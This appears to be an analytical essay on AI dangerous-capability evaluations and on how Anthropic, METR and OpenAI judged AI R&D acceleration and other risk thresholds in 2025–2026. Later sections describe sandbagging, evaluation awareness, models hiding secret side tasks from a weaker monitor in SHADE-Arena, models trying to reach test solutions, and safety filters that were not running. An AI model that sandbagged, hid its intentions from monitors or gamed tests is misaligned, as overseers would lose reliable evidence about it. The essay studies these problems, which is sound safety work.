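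Anthropic defines a doubling as two years of ordinary progress in one year. It compares the current pace with what it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest extended progress it saw before AI contributed much. To meet the standard, automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the pace of progress, because limits such as computing power may hold it back.

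This answers METR's objection that research could speed up enormously before AI replaced anyone. It also avoids giving models another fixed list of tasks. Even long tasks were starting to saturate. Mythos 5.2 solves a clear majority of the problems on an internal benchmark where each problem represents about a month of unpublished academic work. But a trend takes time to appear, and the research that produced it is over by then.

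By autumn the estimates were close to two. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the results of METR's 11-week investigation at Anthropic. Mowshowitz collects some of the company's own figures in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems).

| Estimate | Date in 2026 | Pace of progress compared with the earlier trend |
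|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's August Risk Report | August | Less than 2× |
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card | September | At least 1.5× |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | October | About 1.7× |
| METR's investigation | 5 November | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 system card | 9 November | 1.88× (95% interval 1.62 to 2.28) |

METR attributed most of the recent acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. After reading the unredacted August report, METR also thought the public version understated the speed-up, which it calculated as 1.97× from the private figures. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. Based on the November findings, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic now appeared to have crossed it.

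In the Mythos 5.2 system card, dated 9 November, Anthropic said that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it amended its prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, to say that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

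The two statements are compatible, because one concerns a single released model and the other the company's research as a whole. Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks Anthropic should have counted Mythos 5.2. Anthropic re-estimated the trend 100 times, and 32 of the estimates were 2× or more. Opus 4's uplift trial implied a similar chance, roughly 29%, that the model's true uplift was above the limit, and in 2025 Anthropic considered that too close to rule out. The comparison is imperfect, because the newer threshold also depends on what caused the acceleration and whether it will continue. But Anthropic would have had difficulty clearing Mythos 5.2 under its 2025 standard of proof.

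The released model may also be the wrong one to assess against a threshold about research inside Anthropic, which depends mostly on the company's internal models. METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released, and the company's staff use more advanced models that are not public.

Outsiders cannot check the forecasts behind the determination. Anthropic redacted forecasts for future models from METR's report, and the prospectus does not name the models concerned or state how much acceleration is expected. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details could help other developers go faster, and promised a report on where the company stood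 against its policy.

In the same month, OpenAI used a more familiar method, testing GPT-6.2 Astra on diagnosing failed experiments, writing fast low-level code and training small models. It determined that the model met the High threshold for AI self-improvement, which none of the GPT-5.6 models had met in July. Anthropic had largely stopped relying on similar short tasks to rule out the danger. These tasks are less of a problem for OpenAI because it used high scores to support a finding of danger and wasn't trying to rule danger out. Mowshowitz thinks the tests are too narrow alone but good enough when combined with OpenAI's experience of using the model.

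Neither finding led to a halt. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with expanded monitoring and tighter containment for internal training. Anthropic's policy calls for "eyes on everything", which means recording critical development work and using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people and models. It also calls for ambitious security research and systematic tests of whether models have dangerous goals. Anthropic recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry at this point, but says it cannot commit to following them alone.

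## What a theory of evaluation would have to supply

From 2024 to 2026, test results often did not settle whether a model was dangerous, and developers relied on expert judgment and precaution instead. They may have had no alternative, because no theory connects a test score to a level of risk. The lack of such a theory is easy to document, but it is harder to show that this is why developers acted as they did.

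### The call for a science of evaluations

Apollo Research's *We Need A ‘Science of Evals’* (2024) described the testing of the time as "much more an art than a science". It cited evidence that scores could change for reasons unrelated to ability. Small changes to prompt format had shifted some open models' accuracy by up to 76 percentage points, and Anthropic had found that labelling answer options (1) instead of (A) could shift a score by about five points. The prompting method could even change which model ranked higher. Google reported that its Gemini Ultra had beaten GPT-4 on a general-knowledge test by using a new prompting method, but GPT-4 still won when both models used a more standard one. Days later, Microsoft used its own method to raise GPT-4's score slightly above Gemini Ultra's.

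Apollo Research compared AI evaluation to aviation. In the early 1900s, pioneers were trying to get planes to fly reliably, and statistical analysis supported the safety standards only after about 1960. In a mature science of evaluation, people would agree on what a test measures and on what follows from each result.

A reply in the *2024 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* praised the proposal but raised the question of "reinventing the wheel". Other fields already have some of the methods. For example, when a marking scheme changes, educational testers can mark the same scripts under both schemes and convert the old pass mark. Anthropic could have tried to convert its uplift threshold this way when Deloitte changed its marking scheme in 2025.

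The *Singapore Consensus* (2025) concludes that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour". This research agenda came out of a conference in Singapore in April 2025, a month before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. Its more than 100 contributors included staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It identifies three common weaknesses in existing tests: they may measure skill at taking tests instead of real ability, their results may not carry over to real conditions, and they may not capture abstract concepts such as deception.

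The *Singapore Consensus* also argues that better measurement would reduce the need for large safety margins. Anthropic's treatment of Opus 4 fits this argument, since the uplift trial had too few participants to justify a smaller margin.

The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that their models would give novices meaningful help. It also found that reliable testing before release had become harder, partly because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. These findings do not show that a better theory of evaluation would have changed the companies' decisions.

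### Five missing components

A developer would need to know how much real help a model with a given score provides. A blood-pressure reading is useful to a doctor because long studies have recorded how often people with each reading later had strokes. Biology tests have almost no such record. The Active Site laboratory trial let participants choose among several models, so it provides at most one rough data point relating scores to real help. Suppose that later trials found an uplift of 1.2× for models scoring 30% on a virology test and 2× for models scoring 50%. A developer could then estimate about 1.6× for a model scoring 40%, and the next trial could check the estimate. Adding more questions to the test would not help because, as Barnett and Thiergart point out, a score of 60% predicts similar performance on other questions from the same set, but real-world tasks do not come from that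 set.

Thresholds would also need known error rates. Apollo Research wanted tests to support claims about probability, for example that a bad outcome has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring under normal use. Making that claim with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 trials that resemble normal use, with no bad outcome in any of them. The error rate of a capability threshold is even harder to measure because each trial requires a different model. To show with the same confidence that a threshold clears fewer than 5% of dangerous models, testers would need it to catch every model in a collection of 59 already known to be dangerous, and nobody has such a collection.

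Evaluators also lack an upper limit on how much ability weak elicitation can miss. Apollo Research suggested measuring how much compute it takes to bring out a behaviour for the first time. A developer might then report that a model failed after $1 million of elicitation effort, when the relevant attackers could spend at most $100,000. A claim about what those attackers could achieve is easier to support than one about everything the model could ever do. It could still be wrong, because a model that narrowly fails at several component skills might learn what it lacks from material in the prompt.

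Whether testers can outdo attackers also depends on the developer's security. Barnett and Thiergart note that testers have an advantage partly because they have versions of the model without safety training and can train it further. Anyone who stole the weights could do the same. Anthropic designed its ASL-2 security to stop only opportunistic thieves, so its inability arguments for models at that level were weakest against more determined ones.

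Developers also lack a rule for combining tests and expert opinions that disagree or overlap. Suppose a developer starts with a 10% probability that a model is dangerous, and four results each come out three times as likely if it is. If the results are independent, the probability rises to 90%. If all four reflect a single shared judgment, it rises only to 25%:

Independent: odds of 1 to 9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 9 to 1, or 90%

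Fully overlapping: odds of 1 to 9 × 3 = 1 to 3, or 25%

The difference matters in practice because Deloitte had a part in four of the main biology results for Opus 4. For expert opinion, the *Singapore Consensus* mentions the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates, read one another's anonymized reasons and then revise their estimates. This would at least record how far the experts disagreed and why, though it would not settle how much weight a developer should give them against a test.

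Finally, a developer would need to forecast when a test will saturate. If scores rise by two points a month and are 20 points below the rule-out threshold, the test will saturate in about ten months. A developer that needs six months to build safeguards should start within four. Anthropic did reasonably well at this without a theory when it gave three months' warning before Opus 4. But predicting saturation did not give the company a replacement test. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that by August 2026 Anthropic had become less confident about the risk from automated research, because its task-based tests had begun to saturate. A forecast based on past scores would also miss a sudden jump from better elicitation.

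### When a model may not be trying

All five components rest on the assumption that the score reflects what the model can do when it tries. Evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested) and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) both undermine that assumption. These problems do not explain why the 2025 biology tests saturated, because underperforming would lower a model's score, but they matter for the rule-outs that developers still attempt, such as Anthropic's for novel weapons.

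Anthropic looked for sandbagging in its dangerous-capability tests of Claude Opus 4.6. It drew 1,000 transcripts at random from several versions of the model and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade them for refusals, deliberate errors and unhelpful answers. A researcher reviewed the flagged cases and found no explicit sandbagging. If the method catches every explicit case, this result gives 95% confidence that fewer than 0.3% of such transcripts contain one. If it catches only half, the limit is about 0.6%. The result provides little evidence about sandbagging that leaves no visible sign.

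To check for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, Anthropic looked for tasks on which the model had got worse during training. Eight of roughly 200 tasks showed a clear drop. On three CBRN tasks, later versions refused more often, while a version without safety training did not refuse and scored highly. Two tests of AI research were nearly saturated, and one hacking score had fallen because of a quirk in shorter contexts. Anthropic had no clear explanation for the drops on the other two CBRN tasks, though a brief investigation suggested harmless variation. This method can catch a model that starts to hold back partway through training, but not one that hides part of a steady improvement. Anthropic acknowledged that subtle, unspoken sandbagging could easily go undetected.

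Anthropic thought it unlikely that current models would sandbag consistently without sometimes revealing the intention in their written reasoning. Its SHADE-Arena test suggests that this safeguard is weakening. Testers tell a model to complete a harmful side task in secret while a weaker model monitors it. Claude Opus 4.5 referred to the side task in its reasoning 74% of the time, and Opus 4.6 only 26%. Opus 4.6 completed the side task undetected in 18% of attempts. The models were told to be secretive, so the result shows ability rather than inclination, but it still gives developers less reason to rely on models revealing their intentions than they had with Opus 4.5.

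A more direct check is to intervene inside the model. Anthropic's researchers compared Opus 4.6's internal activity on pairs of prompts, one indicating a test and the other not, and used the difference as a rough representation of evaluation awareness. They then suppressed this representation while the model answered questions from ProtocolQA and Cloning Scenarios. The scores did not change significantly, which is evidence against sandbagging on those questions. But Anthropic's policy did not require these tests, and the suppression may have been incomplete. In a separate test that gave the model an opportunity to commit blackmail, suppression almost eliminated statements about being tested, but signs of unspoken awareness remained fairly common.

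Evaluation awareness had a clearer effect on tests of behaviour. When researchers suppressed one of the four representations they tried, Opus 4.6 cooperated moderately more with misuse and harmful instructions. The model might therefore behave worse in real use than in tests. Anthropic suggested a more favourable explanation, that the model recognises misuse partly by noticing when a situation is artificial, which would also help it outside tests. Anthropic's alignment assessment had also missed some minor misbehaviour that METR (2026) knew of, which gave METR a further reason to doubt the assessment.

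The simplest response is to discard transcripts in which the model mentions a test. Anthropic did this when choosing the main case studies for one set of audits, but called it "far from enough". Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that the company acknowledges in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. Anthropic is making its tests more realistic by basing scenarios on real internal transcripts. It also plans to keep using evidence that does not depend on realistic tests, such as monitoring models after release.

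OpenAI's report of growing evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra supports the same conclusion. The attack on Hugging Face in July raised a different problem. As Kumari notes, OpenAI concluded only that its models became intent on solving the test and tried to get at the solutions, not that they knew they were in a test. Finding the solutions would raise a score, so this behaviour threatens rule-in evidence. OpenAI later tested Astra on recent software flaws, which was a good defence against memorised answers but would not stop a model from finding answers during the test.

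A model can also affect its own score by working on the software that tests it. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that evaluated it, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. A mistaken repair could lower a score even if the model was not trying to hide anything. Anthropic did not consider the risk significant, reasoning that its training was unlikely to produce dangerous goals and that it had found no evidence of them in Opus 4.6. That reasoning is partly circular, since some of the evidence about the model's goals also came from tests. One inexpensive check would be to run an older model with a known score through the repaired software.

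### Did the policy simply work?

The missing theory may matter less than its advocates think. Anthropic's 2025 policy already specified what the company should do when it could not rule out a danger. Engineers do something similar when they build a bridge to hold several times the expected load. On this reading, Anthropic was following its existing plan when it took precautions after its tests failed.

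This fits Opus 4 well, and when a safeguard has few drawbacks, a better theory would often lead to the same decision. But the policy was also supposed to distinguish models that needed safeguards from those that did not, and the published rules did not determine those decisions. Anthropic cleared Sonnet 4 despite virology scores above the rule-out threshold, and it cleared Opus 4.6 for automated research based largely on a staff survey.

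The reading would gain support if outsiders could predict a developer's decisions from its published thresholds and scores alone, or if a developer lifted a provisional safeguard after better tests showed that a model did not need it. So far, Anthropic has instead extended the basic protections to more models.

### Would harder tests be enough?

Developers might need better tests more than they need a theory, since METR believes better tests could still bound current models' abilities, and OpenAI built a new hacking test for Astra within weeks.

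Cybersecurity is an unusually favourable case, however, because testers can safely ask a model to perform the dangerous task itself. In biology, harder questions about viruses would not measure the gap between answering questions and growing a virus. A low score on a difficult test can also be uninformative. Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.6 could take harmful actions rarely enough to avoid detection, but then decided that it had elicited the model's ability too poorly to trust the result, and had no replacement test ready.

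Harder tests would be enough if a new test cleared some models but not others, and later trials with people confirmed that the uncleared models gave more help. A few rounds of this would provide much of the missing link between score and uplift, so the proposal for harder tests may differ from a science of evaluation mainly in where it starts. If new tests kept saturating while trials found little uplift, harder questions would be the wrong solution.

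### Is the gap about attackers?

Even a perfect measurement of a model would not show what an attacker lacks. Anthropic said it was uncertain whether Opus 4.6 could help a state weapons programme because it had limited knowledge of attackers. Barnett and Thiergart note that information about the limits of what a state could do is classified. Better test design would not give a company access to that information.

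This explanation is strongest for state programmes. It is weaker for novices, because researchers can recruit people with little training and observe where they fail, as Active Site did without any secret information. It hardly applies to automated AI research, because Anthropic knows what its own junior researchers do. The company still struggled to decide whether Opus 4.6 could replace them, which suggests a measurement problem that better intelligence would not solve.

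Governments could test this explanation without new evaluations. Several officials with access to the restricted information could separately assess the same model from its existing scores. If they reached similar, confident conclusions, then outside experts mostly lack knowledge about attackers. If they disagreed as much as outside experts do, the scores themselves are probably too hard to interpret. The officials would have to publish only their estimates, not the intelligence.

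### Should developers test the safeguards instead?

A more radical objection builds on Barnett and Thiergart's view that no finite set of tests can put an upper limit on what a model can do. They doubt that fine-tuning can solve the problem for abilities beyond human level, because people have no examples of those abilities to use in training the model to display them. If they are right, a developer would do better to assume that a strong model is dangerous and test whether its safeguards hold, as some researchers had predicted in early 2025.

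The same objection applies to safeguards, because a finite search that finds no jailbreaks does not prove that none exist. Safeguard tests do have practical advantages. A developer can repair a classifier after release, and monitoring can reveal some of the attacks that got past it. The developer also needs only to stop realistic attackers, not to establish the limits of everything the model could do. But it still has to know roughly how capable the model is to decide which attackers to plan for and how strong the safeguards should be.

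A safeguard can also pass its tests and still not be running where people use the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one such case. Anthropic first deployed models with the filters in May 2025, but did not run them on these contractor conversations until April 2026. Jailbreak tests could not have revealed this, because they measure how well filters work where they are running. Checking where filters run is easier than proving that a model lacks an ability, though, and a developer can fix the gaps it finds.

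The case for moving effort to safeguards would be strong if safeguard tests predicted how often attackers get through in practice and how much work it takes them. Developers could compare those predictions with their monitoring records and with the jailbreaks that outsiders report. If attackers repeatedly succeeded in ways the tests had not predicted, safeguard testing would have the same weakness as capability testing.
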